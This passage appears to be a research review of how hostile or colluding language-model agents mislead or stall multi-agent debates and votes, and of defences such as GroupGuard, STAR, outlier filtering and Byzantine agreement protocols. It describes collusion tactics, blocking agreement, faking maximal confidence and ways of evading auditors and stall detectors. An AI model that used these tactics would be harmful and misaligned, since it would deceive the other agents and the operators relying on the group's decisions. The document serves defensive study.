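| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The attacker more than doubled the losses for Llama but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 on the mathematics questions. Nilayam and colleagues found that the attacker drew some of GPT-4.1's debates towards a wrong answer but stopped the honest agents in others from abandoning a right one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

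The last column probably overstates how well a different model protects the other agents. After the replacement, only two of the agents are honest, and one of them is gpt-oss-120b. If it is better at mathematics than Llama, part of the fall from 30.8 to 6.1 per cent comes from counting a stronger agent in place of a weaker one.

These measures record only whether an answer was right and whether it changed, so they don't show how much an agent's initial confidence protects it. An answer that survives an honest debate may still change when an attacker takes part. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 almost never gave up a right answer when there was no attacker, but it gave up about one in 14 when there was one.

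An operator who adds an outside agent can't be sure that it is honest. In another comparison, Nilayam and colleagues replaced one of three Llama agents with an honest copy of gpt-oss-120b, and the honest agents' final accuracy rose from 42 to 71 per cent. With a hostile copy, it fell to 22 per cent. The replacement therefore gains 29 percentage points or loses 20, so it raises accuracy on average if the chance that the outsider is hostile is below 59 per cent.

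Nilayam and colleagues calculate this break-even point from the share of changed answers that end up wrong, and get about 98 per cent. That share was already 89 per cent without an attacker, so it had little room to rise. Neither figure accounts for an attacker who behaves honestly until an important job comes along.

The 2024 experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues used three agents, three rounds and a majority vote. With one hostile member, the accuracy of groups running GPT-3.5 fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first and last rounds, depending on the subject. Results for GPT-4o groups ranged from a six-point loss to a nine-point gain. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o groups gained 2.6 points under the original attack but lost five when the attacker wrote several arguments and another model picked the most convincing.

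Persuasive arguments can also help a group find the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) selected arguments in the same way but found that they led to more truthful answers. Two debaters argued opposing sides to a judge, so one of them was trying to persuade the judge of the right answer. In an ordinary group discussion, only the attacker chooses its arguments for their effect.

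Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that one persuasive adversary can lower accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raise agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. Their abstract doesn't name the models or specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If a group starts at 80 per cent accuracy, a 40 per cent relative fall leaves it at 48 per cent, and a 40-point fall leaves it at 40 per cent. Amayuelas and colleagues had already reported a range of 10 to almost 40 per cent, so the newer figures aren't evidence that the attack has become stronger.

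Both papers find that adding agents or rounds isn't a reliable defence, even though a larger group gives the attacker a smaller share of the vote. If all the honest agents started with the right answer and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of giving in, the attacker would win the vote 51 per cent of the time in a group of three, 35 per cent in a group of five and 19 per cent in a group of nine.

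But the honest agents all read the same argument, so it may mislead them together, as a shared document can. If an argument persuades either all of them or none, the attacker's chance of success stays at 30 per cent whatever the size of the group. Extra rounds of discussion may even help the attacker, because each agent that switches adds to the apparent majority.

### Members who work together

Two hostile members can make their agreement look like independent support. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, tested three tactics in groups of five agents with two colluders:

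- False consensus: the colluders endorse each other's statements with new reasons and question anyone who disagrees. Tao and colleagues use the term for the tactic, not for the agreement that results.
- Targeted suppression: they keep questioning one member, whether or not it is right, until the others discount its views.
- Group exclusion: they support each other and reject whatever anyone else proposes.

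In the shop, a reviewer that checks an independent security database would be an obvious target for the colluders. They wouldn't need to corrupt the database if they could get the group to ignore the reviewer.

The next table shows the average share of questions on which the group chose the wrong answer, across five sets of mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions. In the first row, the two hostile agents spread false information without coordinating.

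| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| False consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

Coordination added 11 to 20 percentage points for the first two models, but at most seven for the third. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller gain from coordination when Tao and colleagues' attack was run on three other models, also with two hostile agents out of five. The attack succeeded in 64.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 61.4 per cent when the two hostile agents didn't coordinate.

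Luo and colleagues also designed a more flexible attack. Each hostile agent judges its partner's latest argument, supports it if it is strong, and offers a different argument for the same answer if it is weak. This lowered the group's average accuracy from 35.7 to 30.3 per cent. The drop is 5.34 percentage points, or about 15 per cent in relative terms, though they call it a relative drop of 5.34 per cent. Most of the drop came from GPT-5-Nano, whose accuracy fell from 29.5 to 17.9 per cent.

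Two hostile members are dangerous even if they ignore each other, because they already hold two of the five votes and need to convince only one honest agent.

### Whether the group's structure helps

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing how differently organised teams of agents perform under attack. It tests ten models in teams of four agents, on tasks in five fields, including healthcare and finance. Some teams have a central orchestrator, some take turns in a fixed order, and in others each agent decides who acts next.

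*TAMAS* includes colluding agents, pairs of agents that contradict each other to derail the work, and "Byzantine" agents. "Byzantine" has a narrower meaning than usual here, covering agents that produce nonsense or errors. Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems are highly vulnerable. But the attacks are designed to trigger harmful actions or leave tasks unfinished, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading argument.

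Each structure gives a hostile member a different opportunity. With an orchestrator, the opportunity depends on whether the hostile member is a worker or the orchestrator itself, as with the false claims in *From Spark to Fire*. In a fixed order, the hostile member always gets a turn, and every agent after it reads its message. If agents choose who acts next, the hostile member can avoid choosing the agent most likely to object. Speaking order matters in honest debates too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that performance changes significantly with each viewpoint's position in the debate.

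Tao and colleagues compared topologies and found that their attacks succeeded in 54 to 57 per cent of cases when every agent could message every other, and in 44 to 48 per cent in three arrangements with fewer links, including a star. But their main results for DeepSeek, also with every agent connected, range from 43 to 46 per cent. The text suggests that both sets of figures come from the same model. If so, the two fully connected results differ by about as much as the apparent benefit of removing links.

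### Warning the honest agents

The simplest defence is to instruct an agent to be suspicious. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, an agent leads a discussion of an engineering problem with an advisor that gives misleading advice. The leader's standard instructions include a warning about misleading advice, and the researchers varied the instructions part by part. They list the instructions among the main influences on the outcome, along with the task, the agents' names, the number of agents and their speaking order.

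This experiment counts how often the leader rejects the wrong answer, accepts it or makes no decision, so it can't show how often a suspicious leader would reject good advice. Kraidia and colleagues found that simple prompt-based defences didn't reliably stop a persuasive adversary. A warning is also hard to word for a real group, because the shop doesn't know which reviewer to warn the others about. If all the reviewers distrust each other, the debate can't correct honest mistakes.

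### Removing suspected members

*GroupGuard* is also the name of a defence that looks for colluders by their behaviour towards each other. An auditing agent labels each message as support, questioning or information, and builds a graph of who supports and who questions whom. It then looks for a different pattern for each tactic:

- For false consensus, it finds members that often support each other. Their suspicion score gives equal weight to this mutual support and to how strongly they question everyone else.
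- For targeted suppression, it looks for a member who receives unusually many challenges, mostly from the same few agents, while its share of supportive messages falls.
- For group exclusion, it combines the mutual support with the share of outsiders that the suspects have questioned.

Suspected agents then answer multiple-choice questions about workplace disputes, with options ranging from accepting criticism to rallying allies against the critic. If an agent's answers confirm the suspicion, the software permanently removes its outgoing links to stop it sending messages to the group. This test raised detection accuracy for false consensus from 63.4 to 83.2 per cent. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it by choosing the polite options.

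One rule for detecting targeted suppression doesn't seem to work as written. It requires a victim to receive a number of challenges more than two standard deviations above the group's average, but in a group of five, no member can be that far above the average. Raising the threshold to three or four barely changed the results, so they probably depend on other parts of the detector.

The defence's average detection accuracy was 71 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and tactic. It slightly outperformed G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that needs training data, in eight of nine comparisons. After it removed suspects from the DeepSeek groups under false consensus, the groups' accuracy returned to 94.2 per cent, close to its normal level.

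Tao and colleagues also report that the share of flagged agents that were really attackers (the precision) ranged from 71 to 90 per cent. Combined with the share of attackers caught, this implies that the defence flagged roughly 7 to 20 per cent of all honest agents, if every test group had two attackers and three honest members. Tao and colleagues consider this low enough to avoid silencing legitimate critics, but the shop could lose an honest reviewer in a sizeable share of attacked debates.

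A much larger share of the flagged agents would be honest if attacks were rare. Suppose one group in 100 contains two colluders and the defence flags 7 per cent of honest agents in every group. Across 100 groups of five, it would flag about 35 honest agents and at most two attackers. The rate for honest agents could be lower in groups without colluders, because colluders provoke arguments that make honest agents look hostile, but Tao and colleagues don't report a rate for such groups.

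Attackers may also learn to avoid the patterns the auditor looks for. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) models debaters that infer their opponents' tendencies and adapt their rhetoric. Two colluders could similarly disagree on minor points and support each other only on the question that matters to them.

### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, corrects misleading messages instead of silencing their senders. It works in four steps after each round:

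1. A language model splits each message into sentences and judges whether each one is true, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. For each sentence it judges false, it describes the error and writes a correction.
3. The software adds up the confidence scores of the sentences judged false. If the total exceeds 0.3, the sender becomes a suspect, and the other agents receive the corrected message.
4. Suspects lose their say in the final vote.

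The next table compares defences against Luo and colleagues' attack. Accuracy is the average of the nine published rates, one for each of three models on each of three question sets. Token use, where Luo and colleagues report it, is relative to a group with no defence.

| Defence | Accuracy | Token use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 1.00× |
| Extra agents that challenge and inspect messages | 43.3% | 1.40× |
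| ARGUS, which corrects messages by reasoning about the goal | 47.7% | 7.66× |
| BlindGuard, which isolates suspects | 48.2% | – |
| G-Safeguard, which isolates suspects | 59.3% | – |
| STAR, excluding votes only | 42.5% | – |
| STAR, correcting messages only | 62.7% | – |
| STAR, both | 69.6% | 2.03× |

Correcting messages helped far more than excluding votes. By the time of the vote, the hostile agents may already have persuaded an honest agent to choose the wrong answer, and removing their votes doesn't correct its vote. STAR wasn't best in every case. With GPT-5-Nano on logic questions, G-Safeguard reached 52 per cent and STAR 41 per cent.

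The results may reflect the verifier's own ability as much as the debate. A model that can identify and correct the false sentences in an argument can often answer the question itself, and its corrections pass that answer to the group. Luo and colleagues don't compare STAR with asking the verifier the question directly. The comparison would matter less for the shop, where a verifier might check a claim about a library but not be able to write the whole feature.

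STAR's threshold is also strict. In one published example, the verifier was only 0.4 confident that a sentence was false, and that was enough to make its sender a suspect. Because the scores are added together, a long explanation with several doubtful sentences is more likely to cross the threshold than a short one, so the defence may penalise agents for explaining themselves. The software can flag up to three of the five agents in a round, although only two are hostile.

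Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught over 70 per cent of hostile agents, but not how often it flagged honest agents or replaced their statements. In the worst case, where an honest dissenter is right and the verifier is wrong, STAR would replace a true statement with a false one and could then take away the dissenter's vote. An operator could estimate this risk by running the verifier on past debates with known answers and no attacker, then counting how many correct objections it changed.

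## Preventing agents from reaching agreement

An attacker who can't persuade a group to accept a wrong answer may still be able to stop it from agreeing on any answer. Suppose nine agents vote, one of them is hostile, and a decision needs six votes. The attacker has to persuade five of the eight honest agents to back the same wrong answer, but it can block a decision by keeping only three of them from voting for the right one. Those three don't have to believe anything false. One might want more evidence, another might prefer different wording, and the third might be waiting for the others to vote.

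If the attacker's messages have a 20 per cent chance of swaying each of the eight honest agents, independently of the others, they sway three or more agents 20 per cent of the time but five or more only 1 per cent of the time. Every agent can still act, unlike in a deadlock over resources.

Under a unanimity rule, a single agent can block a decision. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which proposes ways to waste the resources of automated scam systems, describes a three-member committee that can never agree. One member accepts only a mathematical derivation, another accepts only working code, and the third rejects any early agreement. Each objection makes all three work again, which adds to the bill until an outside limit ends the run.

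### Choosing a number that nobody cares about

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of agents running Qwen3 models could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it to any other.

In each round, every agent proposes a number with a short explanation, reads the other proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

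Even with no attacker, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs reached valid agreement. The rate was 67.4 per cent for the model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8 per cent for the one with 8 billion. It fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16.

The larger model reached agreement in 75.4 per cent of runs with one prompt, but in only 59.1 per cent with another that warned of possible attackers. It also took about twice as long with the warning. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that mentioning attackers is enough to cause the difference, but the other published prompt also assures the agents that everyone is honest and tells them to trust each other. Some of the gap may come from that reassurance.

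The researchers then added one to four attackers, which they controlled through instructions, to groups of eight honest agents running the larger model. The groups reached agreement less often. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups seldom stopped on a wrong value.

This pattern partly reflects the attackers' instructions, which were to prevent agreement and included no number to promote. The experiment therefore shows that attackers can block a decision, but it doesn't compare blocking a decision with steering it.

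### How much the stopping rule explains

An attacker that never votes to stop makes the two-thirds threshold harder to reach. The table shows how many of the eight honest agents could also hold back their stop votes while the group still reached the threshold.

| Attackers | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
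| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With one attacker or none, six of the eight honest agents must vote to stop. So if a single attacker lowers the rate of agreement, its missing vote can't be the reason. Its numbers and messages must have kept the honest agents from converging or made them reluctant to stop. With three or four attackers, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, so a single honest agent can block the decision by mistake.

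Occasional hesitation wouldn't explain the timeouts, though. Suppose the eight honest agents have settled on a number and each votes to stop with 90 per cent probability, independently in every round. If six votes are enough, the game ends in 96 per cent of rounds. If all eight are needed, it ends in 43 per cent of rounds, but still has a 94 per cent chance of ending within five. A strict threshold causes a timeout only if the agents settle very late or at least one keeps refusing to stop.

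The honest agents' instructions gave them a possible reason not to vote to end the game. One line requires all agents to propose the same number to win, while others require only the honest agents to match. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while an attacker's number differed from the rest. With three or four attackers, one such agent would be enough to make the game time out.

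Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game without a stopping vote. Fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B played for a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if they all held the same number at the end. Some attackers pulled towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Success rates were 60 to 90 per cent with no attackers, 0 to 80 per cent with two, and zero with six. Each rate comes from only ten runs, which probably explains much of the spread.

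So agents can fail to converge even when they have no vote to withhold. But this model is small, and the test is also strict because it counts a group as failing if it agreed in an early round but disagreed by the last one.

The two-thirds threshold probably matters most with three or four attackers. With one attacker, the wording of the prompt and the attacker's influence on the other agents are more likely causes of a timeout. The logs could help separate these explanations. If the honest agents' numbers matched for many rounds before a timeout, the vote caused the timeout, whereas a different stopping rule would not have helped if the numbers never matched.

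### An attacker trained to keep three agents apart

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used a task without a vote in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*. Three honest GPT-4o agents and one attacker each occupy a whole-number position on a line from 0 to 20. In every round, each agent sends a short message and chooses its next position. The honest agents succeed if they all reach the same position within ten rounds.

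Each honest agent had instructions to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, which gave ten combinations. Sun and colleagues ran each combination 50 times under each condition. In the runs without an attacker, a neutral fourth agent took its place.

They tested two main kinds of attacker. The prompted attacker was a language model with hidden instructions to stop the other agents from agreeing while appearing cooperative. For the trained attacker, they recorded 1,000 games and used them to train a small network to predict how the honest agents would move. They then trained the attacker against these predictions, rewarding it for prolonging disagreement. This attacker chose only a position, which the software inserted into a ready-made message.

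| Attacker | Runs reaching agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 4.32 |
| Prompted | 86.0% | 4.56 |
| Trained | 83.4% | 4.91 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained attacker is stronger. With 500 runs for each attacker, the standard error of the difference between their agreement rates, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.860 × 0.140 / 500 + 0.834 × 0.166 / 500) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

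The difference of 2.6 points is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, or 1.3 using the rounded rates of 86 and 83 per cent. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The trained attacker also did better than the prompted one in only five of the ten combinations. The evidence that training prolongs disagreement is slightly stronger, since the difference in average rounds is about two standard errors.

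It is much clearer that having an attacker at all does harm, since the fall from 95.2 to 86.0 per cent is about five standard errors. Results for single combinations of agents deserve less weight. With two stubborn agents and a neutral one, for example, agreement rose from 82 per cent without an attacker to 92 per cent with the prompted attacker and 96 per cent with the trained one.

These groups resisted a single attacker fairly well. The lenient rule may be one reason, since a single round of matching positions counted as agreement whether or not any agent recognised it. But the groups were also smaller than those in *Can AI Agents Agree?* and ran a different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule.

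### Honest agents that help the blocker

An agent can block agreement more easily when the honest agents have their own reasons to hold out. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate over projects for up to 15 rounds per game. A deal needed four votes, and one party secretly wanted no deal, so in practice the other four all had to accept. Each of those four had a private minimum, and every game contained at least one deal that met all four minimums.

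The results depended heavily on the model. In games where two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, the reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal 41.5 and 47.0 per cent of the time, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 mini did so about 95 per cent of the time, though GPT-5.4 mini sometimes accepted deals below its own minimum. Every game had a blocker, so these rates don't show how many negotiations would have failed without one.

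Some honest agents rejected acceptable deals because they hoped for better terms. Others expected the blocker to vote no, concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted no themselves, even though four honest votes would have passed it.

Agents that rated each other's trustworthiness after every game usually gave the blocker the lowest score, but the scores alone didn't significantly raise the rate of agreement. Adding instructions on how to use the scores did raise it significantly for Grok. In games with one hard bargainer instead of two, Grok's rate rose from 45.5 per cent without scores to 68.5 per cent with two of the three scoring methods. Gemini benefited less. A plain reminder that the deal can pass without the blocker might achieve some of the same gain, but the study didn't test such a reminder by itself.

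A group that must decide unanimously may stall even without an attacker. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) gave 12 agents the roles of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other 11 to acquit. Of 18 juries, 17 failed to reach a verdict. GPT-4o juries changed about one vote per run. Each role came with biases and favourite arguments, and in 12 of the runs it also came with a fixed opening vote, so the agents had been set up to stand firm. Still, if honest agents stick to their roles this closely, an attacker would need to do very little to prevent agreement.

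Newer models may be more willing to join a majority. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested models in a game where connected agents try to settle on one colour. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different colour from most of its neighbours far less often than the other models did, and it was among the three most successful. But an agent that readily joins the majority is also easier to lead into a wrong answer.

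### Deadlines and default decisions

A deadline guarantees that the voting ends, but the designer still has to choose what happens if the group hasn't agreed by then. This default restores liveness in the formal sense, but it also lets an attacker who prefers that outcome stall until the deadline instead of arguing for it.

In the online shop, either default can help an attacker. If the planner discards code the reviewers haven't agreed on, an attacker can block a security fix by prolonging the dispute. If the planner releases the disputed code, an attacker can get flawed code onto the website without persuading anyone that it is sound.

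A default that looks sensible on average can be a bad choice under attack. Suppose a delayed release costs the shop £1,000, flawed code costs it £10,000, and 5 per cent of versions have a flaw. Releasing by default costs £500 on average, half as much as waiting. But if an attacker stalls only the votes on flawed versions, every release by default costs £10,000.

Knowing the default outcome also affects how honest agents vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three agents each seek the best result for a different group. One agent chose a single plan to put to the vote, and it passed only if all three approved. Otherwise, each group received a fallback payment that the agents knew in advance.

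In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second agent asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, but the first agent proposed one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second agent's group would have lost nine points compared with the fallback, so that agent voted no and everyone received the fallback. Across 120 votes with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the agents approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone. In the other 83 votes, the agent whose group would have lost points always voted no.

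None of these agents was trying to sabotage the vote. But a hostile agent that preferred the fallback could get it by proposing only plans that some honest voter had good reason to reject. The honest voter would then appear in the vote log to have blocked the deal.

The attacker could also mislead the voters about the default. If the second agent had wrongly believed its fallback was 60 points, it would have had reason to reject even the plan it had asked for. In the shop, a false note saying that the old currency feature works well could make reviewers more willing to let a vote on its replacement fail.

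A system can also decline to decide. *RAudit* (2026) describes one that responds to lasting disagreement by listing the answers still in dispute, the missing evidence and a question that would settle it. This helps whoever takes over, but an attacker could trigger it on purpose, just as they could trigger the handover at a spending cap. For the shop, the safest default is probably to leave the website as it is and ask a person, with a shorter deadline for security fixes because delaying those is harmful.

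Some systems end a discussion early when it seems to have stalled. Ersoz's software stopped after three consecutive rounds of voting in which no juror changed its vote, which happened well before the limit of 150 turns. An attacker could defeat this check by switching its own vote each round, so that the software never detects a stall and the jury continues to the limit.

### A leader who breaks the tie

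A leader with the final say can end any stalemate. In *Meta-Moderator* (2026), a single moderator decides when a debate stops and what its answer is, so no debater can block the result by withholding agreement. But an attacker who controls the moderator, or learns how to persuade it, gains power over both. If a group of 12 agents includes four attackers and picks its leader at random, the leader will be an attacker a third of the time.

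A weaker kind of leader proposes an answer for the others to vote on. A hostile leader of this kind can't impose a wrong answer, but it can waste its turn by proposing one that the others will reject. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, simulated two such systems and found that the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents. The delay stayed at about 221 seconds in a system without a leader, where evaluators scored all the answers at once.

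The simulation assumed the worst case, in which all the hostile agents lead before any honest one. If the order is random, a group of four hostile and eight honest agents has an average of 4/9 hostile leaders before the first honest one, so most such groups would lose no turns. The order must also be hard to predict, or an attacker could prepare an attack on the next honest leader.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Aegean, a protocol in which agents elect a new leader when the current one becomes unreachable. The paper's proof covers agents that stop responding but not agents that lie. A hostile leader could keep starting new rounds without ever announcing a result. It would still be reachable, so the other agents might have no reason to replace it.

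### Leaving out the agents that never agree

Aegean's software can end the discussion without asking the agents, once a set number of their answers match for several rounds in a row. With three agents, the rule might require two matching answers in two consecutive rounds. To block this, an attacker has to make one of the honest agents change its answer, since always disagreeing isn't enough.

Requiring agreement to hold for more rounds protects against hasty decisions but gives an attacker more chances to break the agreement. Suppose the attacker unsettles an honest agent in 30 per cent of rounds. A group that needs two undisturbed rounds in a row then takes about 3.5 rounds on average to get them, while a group that needs five takes about 16.5.

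Anand and Pappas tried removing outliers before the agents saw them. If a group might contain two attackers, the software drops the two highest and two lowest numbers from each round. With this filter, agreement rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The filter also worked when they set it for six attackers but the group had fewer or none.

The attackers in this test pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers that fall among the honest agents' proposals. For example, if the honest agents were split between 20 and 25, the attacker could back whichever number was losing support and keep the two sides balanced.

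Ignoring an outlier is also harmless in a game where the agents may agree on any number. In the shop, the reviewer who keeps rejecting the code may be the only one who looked up the library's known flaws, and a rule that drops persistent dissenters would release the code anyway. A better rule would require each rejection to name a specific fault, which the coder or a test program would then check. The vote would proceed without that reviewer only if the fault does not exist. The attacker could still invent a new fault each time, so the shop would also need to limit how many false alarms one reviewer can raise.

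## Voting and aggregation rules that tolerate bad inputs

Dropping the highest and lowest numbers, as Anand and Pappas did, limits the harm a bad member can do, even if no one knows which member is bad. Designers of distributed systems have studied rules like this for decades. Byzantine agents are named after the problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease set out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982).

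Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders the others (the lieutenants) to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

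To hold a vote, each general takes a turn as commander and sends out an opinion. The loyal generals then all have the same list of opinions, so they reach the same decision if they apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

If the messages are private and unsigned, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 generals, so it needs four to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two.

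### Why one traitor defeats three generals

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he received an order to retreat. The second condition still requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal, tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he has to attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first condition.

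Six generals can't cope with two traitors either. If a method worked for six, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, and no method works for three generals with one traitor.

With four generals and one traitor, a simple procedure works:

1. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order arrived.
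3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders, or retreats if there is no majority.

If a lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they act alike.

This takes nine messages. Seven generals, two of them traitors, need another layer of relaying, for a total of 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. In a multi-agent system, ordinary software could relay the copies without calling a model, so even 156 messages would probably use less compute than a round of debate.

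### Signatures and shared channels

The 3f + 1 bound exists because a traitor can tell different people different things without getting caught. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. A treacherous Lieutenant 2 couldn't forge a loyal commander's signature on an order to retreat. If a treacherous commander sent conflicting orders, the lieutenants could compare them, see the same signature on both and apply the same fallback, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues prove that a protocol with signed messages works for any number of traitors.

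A channel that shows everyone the same message has a similar effect, because a sender can't send different messages to different members. The honest members then always agree on what each member said. They must still be a majority for their votes to decide the outcome, so a vote with f faulty members needs at least 2f + 1 participants.

In the online shop, the planner collects the reviewers' votes and announces the result, so a reviewer cannot tell two colleagues different things. The 3f + 1 bound matters little there, but the vote depends entirely on the planner being honest. A dishonest planner could send each reviewer a different version of the code, and the reviewers can't message each other to compare. Lamport and colleagues point out that no protocol can guarantee agreement between two loyal generals who can communicate only through traitors. The bound matters more when agents from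 several companies message each other directly, with no orchestrator they all trust.

Agents reading a shared channel can also get different values from the same message. Lamport and colleagues give the example of several processors reading the same wire, where a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Ordinary language can be ambiguous in the same way. If a reviewer writes "fine apart from the rounding" in the shop's notebook, one agent could take it as approval and another as rejection. A fixed field with two permitted values avoids this.

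### Giving confident agents more weight

The generals' votes all count equally, although some agents are better informed than others. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose CP-WBFT, which relies on how confident each agent is. It has two steps:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
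2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

One way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask it for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Another is to train a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the answer is right.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "Byzantine". With the classifier, the group chose the right answer every time on both mathematics and safety questions, in all seven network arrangements. With self-reported confidence, it was right 90 to 100 per cent of the time on mathematics but only 20 to 40 per cent on safety.

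They contrast this with the classical limit, under which fewer than a third of the members can be faulty. That limit covers members that may do anything, including lie about their confidence. But the six Byzantine agents in their tests were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside one GPT-4o mini, and none of them was trying to mislead anyone. In the mathematics test with self-reported confidence, 59 to 70 per cent of all initial answers were right, so the weaker agents must have answered at least half the questions correctly at first.

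The test was also very small, with ten questions per task. The researchers picked these questions because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. An arrangement that answered all ten correctly could still have a true accuracy of about 72 per cent. The researchers also tested all seven arrangements on the same questions.

Self-reported confidence is easy to exploit. Suppose five agents discuss how many decimal places a yen price needs. Four honest agents answer "none" with confidence 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and an attacker answers "two" with confidence 1.00. In the first step, every honest agent that hears from the attacker adopts its answer. The second step alone would also favour the attacker, because the honest agents' average confidence is 0.875. Adding up the confidence for each answer would be safer here, because "none" would win by 3.5 to 1.

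*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an attacker that always reported a confidence of 1.0. In one test, four GPT-5 agents, two weaker honest agents and one attacker were all connected to each other. On 30 common-sense questions, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85 to 17 per cent.

The classifier is harder to fool because it doesn't depend on what an agent claims, but it needs internal data from every model. The shop could use it on models it runs itself, but the owner of an outside reviewer could send made-up data or refuse to send any.

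### Having a panel score the answers

DecentLLMs, the leaderless system that Jo and Park simulated, ignores the confidence of the agents that write the answers. A group of workers answers the question without seeing each other's work, and a separate panel of evaluators does the judging:

1. Every evaluator gives every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts and whether its logic holds together.
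2. The evaluators exchange their scores through a protocol that stops anyone from sending different scores to different colleagues.
3. For each answer, the software finds the geometric median of the panel's scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

A median limits the effect of an extreme score. If nine evaluators score an answer at about 80 and one scores it at zero, the average drops by about eight points but the median barely moves.

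On 100 difficult exam questions, the winning answer was right 71 per cent of the time. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 per cent for two kinds of leader-based voting, but they didn't run those systems. They assumed that one would choose the answer about a third of the way down the ranking and the other would choose the middle answer. The comparison therefore shows that answers near the top of the panel's ranking are more often right, but it is weak evidence of how well leader-based voting works.

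The panel was tested against attackers on a single question. One of ten workers submitted a bad answer, and hostile evaluators gave it full marks and every other answer zero. With eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer against up to six hostile ones. With seven hostile evaluators, it chose the attacker's answer, even though honest evaluators still outnumbered them eight to seven.

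Going by the published scores, the ordinary median of each answer's total would have withstood all seven hostile evaluators. The median of 15 scores is the eighth in order. The seven gave the best answers zero, so the median for those answers is the lowest honest score, 66. They gave the attacker's answer 100, so its median is the highest honest score, 39. The geometric median probably failed because the honest evaluators spread their points differently across the five criteria, while the hostile ones all gave identical marks.

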